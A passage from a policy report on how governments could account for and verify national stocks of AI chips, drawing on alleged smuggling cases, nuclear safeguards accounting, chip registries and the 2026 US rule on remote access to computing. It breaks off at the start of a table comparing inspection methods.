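A simple count might have failed too. Avellar and Grunewald cite the case as a warning to inspectors, because the defendants allegedly put non-working copies in place of servers that had already gone to China. An inspector who counted the machines and compared their labels with the inventory could have found nothing wrong. To detect the swap, the inspector would have needed to check that the machines worked.

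Officials could also check declared chips against electricity records. Prosecutors say that Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, which would need around 150 MW based on the earlier power figures for H100s and Blackwell chips. If Company-1 had been required to declare its power supply along with its chips, officials could have noticed that it had far too little power to run them. Company-1 could still have claimed that it had stored or sold the servers, but then it would have had to produce warehouse or sales records.

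### The Megaspeed affair

Someone did compare imports with a count of equipment in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports.

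This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling. Some chips could have been in transit or in storage, Nvidia may not have seen every site, and Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully. Epoch AI allows for these possibilities by letting the number of diverted chips fall to zero in its simulations. Because Nvidia sold the chips, it had an interest in the result, so an independent count would be stronger evidence.

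Re-export records would be useful even if they showed nothing illegal. If customs data showed 50,000 chips leaving for permitted countries, those exports would largely explain the gap. If no such exports appeared, investigators could ask for the serial numbers of the missing chips and the date each last appeared in an inventory.

Megaspeed denies evading export controls, and no publicly known finding, from the Malaysian investigation or elsewhere, has settled whether it did. C4ADS has also examined the company's complicated ownership and found that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A chip count would not reveal such ties, since every chip could be in the right building regardless of who controls the company.

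### Chips sold inside the United States

Hao Global bought its chips without telling the seller they would leave the United States. According to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, the company paid Lenovo $10.8 million in October 2024 for 60 circuit boards that could each hold up to eight H100s. Lenovo was told the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Epoch AI, citing a plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s that probably reached China through Hao Global.

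Lenovo's records showed a domestic sale, so there was no export licence or declared foreign customer to compare with another country's records. The flight should have produced an export filing, and a truthful one would have shown H100s leaving for a destination that required a licence. If the filing misdescribed the goods, the American and foreign records could have matched without either listing an AI chip.

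Someone would have had to visit the supposed American user or ask it to declare its stock. An exporting country therefore needs to track chips at home too, even if it trusts its own companies more than foreign ones. Otherwise its book inventory would include up to 480 chips from this sale that were already in China.

### Which comparison would have worked?

Few of the relevant customs records are public, so the answers below are inferences from the alleged facts.

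| Case | Exports against partner's imports | Imports against re-exports | Book inventory against a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade's 27 servers | Probably no suspicious difference | Would work if the freight company described the goods accurately | Would show all 27 missing |
| Super Micro | Probably no suspicious difference | Would work if the brokers described the goods accurately | Could miss the loss if inspectors did not test the servers |
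| Megaspeed | Probably no suspicious difference | Could explain the gap or make it more suspicious | Showed about 50,000 chips unaccounted for |
| Hao Global's first purchase | No foreign customer in the seller's records; a false export description could hide the flight | Little use, because the boards were never declared as imports for local use | Would show the boards missing at the American address |

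Matching exports with imports works poorly here because all four cases involve a real sale and, as far as anyone knows, a real delivery. The method would be better at finding a shipment that never reached its declared country. It also gives investigators a reliable starting figure. Nvidia's count of 86,000 was useful only because they could compare it with the import total of 136,000.

Chinese customs records could make the re-export comparison stronger. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer may have less reason than a foreign exporter to disguise them. If China recorded 216 H100s arriving from Malaysia and Malaysia had no record of a matching export, both governments would know which shipments to investigate. China has little reason to share such records while the United States uses them to enforce controls against it, but it might agree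 to share them under a treaty that limited both countries.

Large diversions are also easier to spot in national accounts than small ones. A loss of 50,000 chips should be hard to miss in Malaysia's total if every operator reports its stock. The loss of the 216 chips in the Earthmade shipment could be mistaken for a late delivery or a typing error. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would help to find those chips only if the rules covered small buyers and individual chips.

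The date of a count also matters. Grunewald and Fist retell a report by the news site The Information that a Chinese company allegedly bought about 2,400 H100s through Malaysia for $120 million. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks before they went to China. If the account is right, an inspector who visited during those weeks would have found every chip in place, with matching papers, and only a later visit would have shown them missing. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in response to separate reports, that it had seen no substantiation of sham data centres built to deceive it.

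## How can chips be counted when they last for years and change hands?

A country could keep a running account of its chips and check it once a year against a physical count. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades, because plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. The method suits chips, which come in whole units with serial numbers, but it requires a correct starting count and proof of what happened to every chip removed from the account.

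### How nuclear material accounting works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors check the declarations. Operators keep a separate account for each "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. They take a physical inventory, usually once a year, and work out:

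material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, and the closing stock is what people find when they check. According to a US Department of Energy glossary, the difference between the two should be zero where operators handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Any other result points to a problem that somebody should investigate, perhaps an accounting mistake. Operators who handle material in bulk, as powder or liquid, expect a nonzero difference because no measurement is exact and some material stays in the equipment.

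At a large reprocessing plant, the error in measuring plutonium can exceed the amount needed for a weapon. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A standard error of 1% would be 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or over 260 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

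The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists an initial report of the starting stock, inventory change reports for each later movement, and material balance reports for the result of each inventory. The IAEA also matches what a shipper reports sending with what the receiver reports getting. When one plant weighs a container of powder at 100 kg and the next weighs it at 99.7 kg, the difference may come from their scales. Chips are counted instead of weighed, so if a seller reports shipping 800 and the buyer reports receiving 792, someone has miscounted or eight chips are missing.

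### The same calculation for chips

Suppose a country holds 20,000 chips at the start of the year. It imports 15,000, exports 2,000 and scraps 500, so its book inventory is:

20,000 + 15,000 − 2,000 − 500 = 32,500

A count finds 31,000 chips, so 1,500, or about 4.6% of the book inventory, are unaccounted for. If they are H100s, they could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about 20 days.

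Matching trade records would miss this loss, as it would the undeclared re-exports described earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers physical inventories the most reliable way to detect losses that build up slowly, even in nuclear plants with daily monitoring.

If nobody counts the chips, the error stays in the books. Suppose the country imports 10,000 chips the next year, exports 1,000 and scraps 1,500. Its books will show 40,000 chips when it has 38,500, and they will still be 1,500 too high ten years later.

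The next year's account should open with the 31,000 chips that people counted. That year's account could then balance even though the 1,500 chips are still missing, so officials need a separate list of unresolved losses. They should also add up small differences across years, because a country that loses 300 chips a year would stay within a 1% tolerance each year but would lose 1,500 over five years.

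Separate accounts for each site would help investigators find the loss:

| Place | Book inventory | Count | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre A | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Data centre B | 9,500 | 8,300 | 1,200 |
| Resellers' warehouses | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| Repair depot | 1,000 | 1,100 | −100 |
| Country | 32,500 | 31,000 | 1,500 |

The depot has 100 chips too many, perhaps because data centre B sent them for repair without recording the move. Recording the move would reduce B's loss to 1,100 and leave the national total unchanged.

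### Chips installed before reporting began

The opening figure is the easiest one to falsify, because there is no earlier account to compare it with. In its initial report to the IAEA in 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on one occasion. The IAEA's chemical analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the dispute became an international crisis.

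The balance cannot reveal an opening figure that is too low. If the country above had really started with 23,000 chips and hidden 3,000 of them, its book inventory would still be 32,500 and inspectors would still find 31,000 at the declared sites, because neither number includes the hidden chips.

Public information could not fill the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered data on about 500 systems from company announcements, rankings and news searches, and estimated that these covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Manufacturers' sales files would be a better starting point. If Nvidia and the server builders had shipped 26,000 chips to addresses in the country since 2020, and 3,000 of those were recorded as exported or scrapped, an opening declaration of 20,000 would leave another 3,000 unexplained. The files would miss chips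 that arrived through foreign resellers or smugglers.

Governments could reduce the work of counting by starting with recent models. They could also let each other correct the opening figure without penalty for a year or two, since many would be counting for the first time. An honest mistake would matter less as the chips aged. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, in five years a chip left out of today's count would have about a tenth of the computing power of a new one.

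### Resale and leasing

Different organisations may own, operate and use the same chip. Suppose a finance company in country A owns 4,000 chips and leases them to a data centre in country B. If each country declares the chips its companies own or operate, both will include the 4,000. If A leaves them out because they are abroad and B leaves them out because a foreign company owns them, neither country will report them.

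The simplest rule is for the country where a chip is located to count it and record its owner and operator separately. A lease or sale that leaves the chip in its rack would then change the recorded owner or operator but not the national total. Counting hardware cannot solve the separate problem of customers who rent the chips over a network from another country.

When a chip changes hands, both parties should report the transfer. Otherwise, a seller could remove 500 chips from its account by naming a buyer that never received them. If the named buyer must confirm the delivery, the chips stay in the seller's account until it does, though the two companies could still collude.

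Chips in transit create another loophole, as an owner could tell every visiting inspector that the missing ones had just left. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests requiring data centres and warehouses to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. This would inconvenience distributors, who depend on moving stock quickly, but even a few days would give inspectors a chance to check the chips.

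### How long chips last

Companies expect their servers to remain useful for about five or six years. In 2025, Meta began to spread the cost of most of its servers over 5.5 years, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five. Accountants choose these periods to reflect economic value, so a chip may keep working for much longer. Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, ran from 2018 to late 2024.

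Far fewer chips seem to leave service through breakdowns. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied errors over 11.7 million chip-hours on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Most faults never need to enter a national account, because the hardware can replace a bad row of memory with a spare after a restart. Such recovery mechanisms dealt with 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. Engineers replace a chip when the repair keeps failing.

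Another version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, gives a rough idea of how often that happens. Over about two and a half years, six of 848 chips (0.71%) had serious memory errors, mostly while the machine was being tested, and the researchers thought engineers had probably replaced them. This is about 0.3% a year, or roughly 90 chips a year in a country with 32,500. The true rate must be higher because chips also fail in other ways.

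The rate could be much higher. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory over 54 days. If each interruption had meant replacing a different chip, the rate would be about 9% a year, and the country would lose around 2,900 chips. Many of the interruptions probably needed only a restart, but a government with 1,500 missing chips could cite Meta's figures and blame breakdowns. Officials would therefore be unwise to accept a standard failure rate as evidence in place of the broken chips.

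Large sites also keep spare chips. Cui and colleagues calculate that a big training job would need 5% more chips than it uses at any moment to be available 99.9% of the time. In a country with 31,000 working chips, that would mean about 1,550 spares, so a careless count that skipped the storerooms could produce the whole discrepancy.

Repairs under warranty need their own entries. A data centre may send 300 faulty chips to a repair centre abroad and get back 250 different ones, with a refund for the rest. The country should record this as 300 exports and 250 imports. If the shipping clerk labels the faulty chips "parts for repair" and nobody records the exports, the country's count will be 300 too high.

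### Proving that a chip was scrapped

If chips last six years, a country with a steady stock of 32,500 would retire about 5,400 a year. Retirement is therefore likely to remove more chips from the accounts than breakdowns do, and a cheat could easily use it to hide diverted chips. If the 500 chips that the country reported as scrapped had really gone to a smuggler, the books would still match the count.

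*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying the decommissioning of obsolete chips as a "wicked problem", one with no clean technical solution. Baker proposes special elimination facilities, where inspectors would watch the chips being destroyed or leave cameras running. The operator would bring in chips with known serial numbers, and the country could subtract them from its count only after the facility confirmed their destruction. Somebody must also test that the chips are real, because the operator could bring in dummies instead.

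Baker's alternative is to make owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. This requires less supervision at the end, but the warehouse must be guarded for many years, and whether a chip is obsolete depends on what it would be used for. After five years of improvement at the rate above, 10,000 old chips would still match about 1,000 new ones. They would use a lot of electricity, which matters to a business but perhaps not to a secret military project. Storage would work better for a rule that covers only the largest projects of the day than for one with a fixed limit, such as 10²⁴ operations.

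Many owners would rather sell their old chips than destroy them. The accounts should make resale easy to report, because heavy paperwork for a lawful sale gives owners a reason to report the chips as scrapped instead.

### Boards, servers and copied serial numbers

Counting servers is quicker than counting chips, but it can give the wrong total because technicians move parts between servers. In a data centre with 100 eight-chip servers, technicians might take all 16 chips out of two servers to repair others. The data centre would still have 100 servers, so an official who multiplied by eight would report 16 chips too many. Spare boards can cause an undercount because they hold chips but are not in any server. Each record should therefore start with the chip, then name the board, server and rack that contain it.

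The word "chip" needs a definition because each of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin packages contains two large dies. Nvidia first named its Rubin rack for its 144 dies and later for its 72 packages. If one country counted dies and another counted packages, their honest counts of the same hardware would differ by a factor of two.

Serial numbers prevent many of these mistakes, but printed ones are easy to copy, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check labels and stickers for signs of tampering. A copied number would show up in a central registry if two sites reported it. A smuggler's copy is harder to find because the real chip has gone to someone who doesn't report it, so the number appears only once.

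Software can read an identifier from inside a working chip, which is harder to fake than a sticker. Makers can also put a secret cryptographic key in each chip, so that it can answer a challenge that a copy could not. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, concluded that such new security hardware would be difficult to introduce and could probably be bypassed. The risk of bypass is a weak reason to leave the hardware out of an accounting system, because defeating it in 1,500 chips is much harder for a smuggler than printing 1,500 stickers.

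### Counting units or counting performance

The number of chips in a country can fall while its computing power rises. An A100 has about 32% of the processing performance of an H100. If a country replaces its 10,000 A100s with 5,000 H100s, it has half as many chips but over 50% more computing power.

The same loss can also look larger or smaller depending on the unit. Suppose that the 32,500 chips in the earlier example are 17,500 A100s and 15,000 H100s, which makes about 20,600 H100-equivalents:

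| What is missing | Share of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 A100s | 4.6% | 480 | 2.3% |
| 1,500 H100s | 4.6% | 1,500 | 7.3% |

Reconciliation gives states another reason to count chips by model and convert later. If they reconciled totals in H100-equivalents instead, inspectors would not know which models were missing, and one surplus H100 could cancel out three missing A100s.

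Performance should also decide when a chip model no longer has to be reported. The mix of chips changes quickly. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the V100 supplied over 90% of the computing power between 2019 and 2021, and the H100 supplied more than half by July 2024. If registries never dropped old models, they would spend much of their effort on chips that contribute little. However, millions of old chips could still be powerful together, so governments should check their total computing power before exempting a model from reporting.

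### What a chip registry would record

A national account needs only totals, while a chip registry follows each item. It would gain an entry whenever something happened to a chip:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The factory finishes and tests the chip | Maker | Opens the record with a model and serial number |
| Sale or lease | Both companies | Owner or operator |
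| Shipment abroad | Exporter and importer | Country |
| Installation | Data centre | Site, rack and server |
| Repair | Data centre and repair centre | Location, and the number of any replacement |
| Destruction | Owner and elimination facility | Closes the record |

The first entry is the easiest to obtain. Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could register nearly all the high-end chips on the market by working with two or three companies. But Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. The registry should therefore begin at the factory, because one that began at the point of sale would miss much of the computing power that Epoch AI counts.

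Recording later transfers depends on many more companies. Convergence Analysis found American precedents for making US companies report transfers, but none for sales between two foreign companies. The United States could try to require those reports by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies its export law to some foreign goods made with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this expansion. With a treaty, each government could instead collect the reports under its own law.

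Baker's scheme would send every chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation, along with details of the machines that make chips. He offers it as an example of what is possible, without recommending it. Governments that found this too revealing could keep serial numbers in national registries and send abroad only totals and the serial numbers of exported chips. If country A exported chips 1 to 800 to country B, and B's registry had no entry for chips 793 to 800, the two could resolve the discrepancy without seeing the rest of each other's lists. But an international body would find it harder to notice a chip that had vanished inside one country.

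Exempting small buyers from a registry would spare universities and start-ups some paperwork, but a smuggler could then avoid registration by splitting a purchase of 1,500 chips into 94 orders of no more than 16. Sellers should at least keep a record of each buyer's name and the chips' serial numbers, so that investigators could spot one person behind many orders.

A refundable deposit might encourage owners to keep their entries up to date. At 5% of the H100's release price, it would be $1,700 per chip, which the registry could repay over five years. That might be enough to persuade ordinary companies, but it would do little to deter smugglers if the reported Malaysian deal for 2,400 H100s is typical, since the buyer allegedly paid about $50,000 per chip.

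### Easier than plutonium to count, harder to contain

Chips can be counted without being dissolved or weighed, so an honest count has no built-in measurement error. A chip is also expensive enough that its owner wants to know where it is. Delta's management software collected data from every chip once a minute, whereas a nuclear plant may have to shut down to take inventory. Few companies make advanced chips, and they test each one at the factory before selling it. By contrast, officials can trace a batch of morphine to a pharmacy but can't follow each dose.

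Chips are harder to contain than nuclear material once they leave the factory. They emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up, and they travel as ordinary freight. The IAEA deals with some 700 facilities that take inventories, many run by large utilities or governments. Chip buyers include thousands of private companies, some of which exist for only a few months. A plutonium plant must also be built before anyone can divert its product, while a chip buyer receives a finished machine.

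The nuclear record gives some reason to think that good accounts deter theft from declared stocks. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The serious failures involved facilities that states had never declared. A government that wanted a hidden stock of chips would probably also leave its declared data centres alone, and instead understate its opening figure or buy through a foreign company so that the chips never entered its books.

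## What happens to the accounts when computing power is rented across borders?

A company can rent AI chips in another country and use them over a network. Customs records don't show the rental because no goods cross a border. A count of chips by location stays correct, but it attributes the computing power to the host country even when foreign companies use all of it. States that wanted to know who can use the chips would have to record the customers too. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required some exporters and foreign data centres to collect part of this information.

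### How a chip serves a user abroad

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model on 6,000 H100s, which it can't lawfully buy, so it rents them from a data centre in Malaysia. Its engineers send their program and data to Malaysia, train the model on the servers there, and download the result. Malaysian customs may have recorded the servers when they arrived two years earlier, but Chinese customs has nothing to record because no hardware enters China. The payment may appear in statistics on trade in services, but those figures also include software and other computer services.

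For years, US export rules did not cover such rentals either. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, though it suggests that some of the chips went on to China.

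The amount of computing power rented across borders could be large. CSIS put ByteDance's leases in Malaysia at 628 MW. If AI servers filled all the leased space, that capacity could power about 400,000 H100s on the assumptions used earlier. This number is in the same range as the estimates of chips smuggled into China, which don't include rented chips.

### Three ways to book the same chips

Imagine that a Singapore firm owns the Malaysian data centre and its 10,000 H100s. The Chinese company rents 6,000, Malaysian businesses rent 1,000, and 3,000 have no customer. States could keep a ledger by the chip's location, by its owner's home country or by its customer's home country:

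| Ledger | Malaysia | Singapore | China | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's home country | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer's home country | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Each ledger adds up to 10,000 chips, so double counting happens only when countries use different ledgers. If Malaysia reports every chip on its territory, Singapore every chip its companies own and China every chip its companies use, the three declarations total 26,000. Countries using different ledgers can also leave out all 10,000, as with the leased chips described earlier.

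The location ledger is the easiest to check, because it matches customs records and an inspector can visit the building. The owner ledger shows who could sell or move the chips. BIS used an owner ledger for approved cloud companies under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, adding up the TPP of the advanced chips owned by a company and its parents and subsidiaries before applying the limits on how much could be abroad. The customer ledger gives the best idea of who could train a large model, but it can change whenever a contract ends.

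"Home country" also needs a definition. If the Chinese company signs the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, a ledger based on the place of registration will credit Singapore with the 6,000 chips. The United States goes by where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this headquarters test applies wherever the subsidiary is.

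Countries could avoid most of these problems with the rule suggested for leased chips, one entry under each chip's location, if they also recorded the customer. They could then work out:

chips available to a country's users = chips in the country − chips rented to foreigners + chips rented abroad

In the example, Malaysia's count falls from 10,000 chips to 4,000, which includes the chips without a customer. China's count rises by 6,000, so the total is still 10,000.

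This would also let governments check rentals against each other's records. Malaysia's figure for chips rented to Chinese companies should equal China's figure for chips rented in Malaysia. If Malaysia declared 6,000 and China only 4,500, the two governments would have to explain the difference of 1,500.

### The US rule on remote access

BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect while BIS was still collecting comments.

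Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. With the H100's exact score of 15,832, the threshold is:

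12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or four racks of GB300s would also be enough. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take just under 40 days to complete the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose as a limit.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold with 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it with only 134,400.

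Splitting a large rental between connected sites does not avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources or balance their workloads as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. But a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without any provider exceeding the limit.

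A 2023 control may cover some of these rentals. It requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the same countries. BIS now says this includes a customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, as Holland & Knight explains. A Chinese company that rented 700 of a site's 1,000 H100s would fall below the new threshold but exceed the 50% mark. If the site had 10,000 chips, renting 700 would meet neither test.

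### Finding the real customer

The new control also covers access through intermediaries. If a developer in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Shenzhen, the exporter must treat the computing power as provided for the Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore advises data centres to ask customers whether they will train models and for whom, and to use contracts that prohibit unauthorised resale.

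Exporters must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask, but they may still accept a false answer if nothing else looks suspicious.

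The requirement still applies after delivery. If a data centre built for Malaysian customers later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though the chips haven't moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

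Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. This transition period applies to data centres providing a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS did not define the phrase, but A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to expect it to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

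An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees. The data centre must provide the computing power exclusively for that purpose, and the exporter must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it receives and what checks were made. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, so the filing alone can't prove that the customer met the condition. Katten also found a conflict in BIS's explanation of the rule, because BIS states elsewhere in it that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

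### Licences and monthly reports

BIS now requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved organisations. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

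The exemption applies if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report the shipments to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product name, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

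Another part of the rule covers Chinese-designed chips made at foreign foundries. Foundries and packaging plants need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, so they have to find out who the designer's ultimate parent is. That information would be useful to a registry that begins at the factory.

### What the rule records and leaves out

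For the five countries, BIS should now have a licence file or a monthly report for most lawful new shipments of advanced chips. The monthly reports are particularly useful for reconciliation because they give the model and quantity shipped, whereas a licence shows only what BIS allowed. They contain much of what Malaysia's trade minister wanted when he asked for a list of importers, but they leave out older shipments, and BIS would have to agree to share them.

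The information about rentals is much less complete:

| Rental or use | What BIS receives under the new data-centre control |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan under a licence | The licence application |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Japan | No routine report; the data centre may have customer checks on file |
| A French company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for its own work | No report of the rental |
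| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in the United States | No report, because the control covers only foreign data centres |
| A Chinese company rents Chinese-made chips in Malaysia that fall outside US export rules | No report |

BIS also does not receive a regular count of the chip-hours each customer used. A licence for 5,000 chips could cover a customer that used them constantly or one that left them idle for half the year. The rule ended the programme under which approved data centres sent BIS inventory reports, so the agency may know more about new customers but less about how many chips are at a site.

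### The doubt about BIS's legal authority

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale questions whether that law lets BIS regulate a service that a foreign company provides with chips already abroad. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing, but Congress had not passed it when BIS issued the rule. BIS's support for the bill suggests that some officials thought the existing law was not enough.

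The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that it still controls physical chips under its remote access rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) quotes its description of the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. Export rules have long depended partly on what the buyer will do with the goods. The argument is stronger when an exporter ships chips to a data centre knowing that it will serve a Chinese company than when an operator that bought its chips years ago takes on a new customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

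BIS's claim that its 2023 control always covered majority users is harder to defend. In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was still considering how to respond to rented computing. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reads this as an admission that the rules did not cover renting. BIS nevertheless advises companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 control as it now interprets it.

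Companies can raise these objections in comments to BIS until mid-January 2027. Malaysia's government has told data centres to comply. Katten suggests clients consider commenting, but also tells them to start screening customers and tracking the capacity allocated to each.

### What a provider can measure

Companies that rent out chips already need records to bill their customers. These normally show how many chips each account had and for how long, which gives the chip-hours. They also show the cluster size, which is the number of connected chips the customer had at one time. Both figures matter because 720,000 chip-hours could be 1,000 chips running for a month or ten chips running for more than eight years, and only the larger cluster could train a big model quickly.

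If tenants bring their own servers to a data centre, the owner may know only how much space and electricity the servers use, so the tenants would have to report the chip-hours.

Providers can identify the account holder, but the real user may be somebody else. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The payment details could reveal that one payer was funding five accounts under different names. Providers and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could produce a large AI model. A reseller would still have to disclose its own customers. Otherwise, the ledger would list a Singapore reseller instead of the Chinese company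 renting through it.

### Comparing capacity installed with capacity sold

An auditor could check a provider's rental records against the number of chips in the building. The 10,000 chips in the Malaysian data centre provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the provider's records account for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Chinese company | 4,320,000 |
| Malaysian businesses | 720,000 |
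| Repairs and testing | 360,000 |
| Idle | 1,080,000 |
| Unexplained | 720,000 |
| Total installed | 7,200,000 |

The unexplained time equals 1,000 chips working all month. The provider may have used the chips itself, lost some records or rented them to a customer it did not declare. The auditor could ask for the machines' activity logs and compare them with the electricity bill. A thousand busy H100s and their servers would use about 940 megawatt-hours in the month, before cooling, and idle ones would use much less. The same comparison would test whether the chips listed as idle were idle.

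The auditor must count the installed chips independently, because if the provider leaves 1,000 chips out of both its inventory and its sales records, the two will still agree. Contracts are also a poor substitute for measured use. A provider might reserve 6,000 chips for one customer and rent them to others whenever they are free, so the capacity it sells could exceed the capacity it has. Adding up the hours each chip worked avoids this double counting.

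Customers have good reason to object to these disclosures. If a company suddenly goes from using 500 chips to 5,000, a competitor who learns of it could infer that the company is about to train a new model. Many data centres have also promised their clients confidentiality. Under the US rule, information about customers may pass to a chip supplier that also does business with their rivals.

An independent auditor could see the bills and meter readings without seeing anyone's program, data or model. The auditor could give customers' names only to the host country's regulator, which would then declare national totals, such as 6,000 chips rented to Chinese companies and 1,000 to local ones. If one well-known customer rented all 6,000, the total would still reveal how much it rents, so the regulator might have to combine several months or publish the figure late. Neither step would help a government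 that doesn't want its rivals to know how much computing power it rents abroad. Without access to the programs, the auditor could confirm how many chips a customer used, but usually not whether the customer used them to run a recommender system or train a model.

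## How could an outsider check a country's declaration?

An outsider could be another government, an international inspectorate or an independent auditor. It needs to know whether the chips on a country's list are where the country says they are, and whether the country left any off the list. Inspectors can check listed chips fairly well by sampling them at random, because they know what to look for and where. Unlisted chips are much harder to find, and the best evidence about them comes from the companies that make and sell chips and the people who work with them.

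### Six ways to check the chips on the list

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of checking a chip's location that they think BIS could introduce within about a year. An international inspectorate could use the same ones:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
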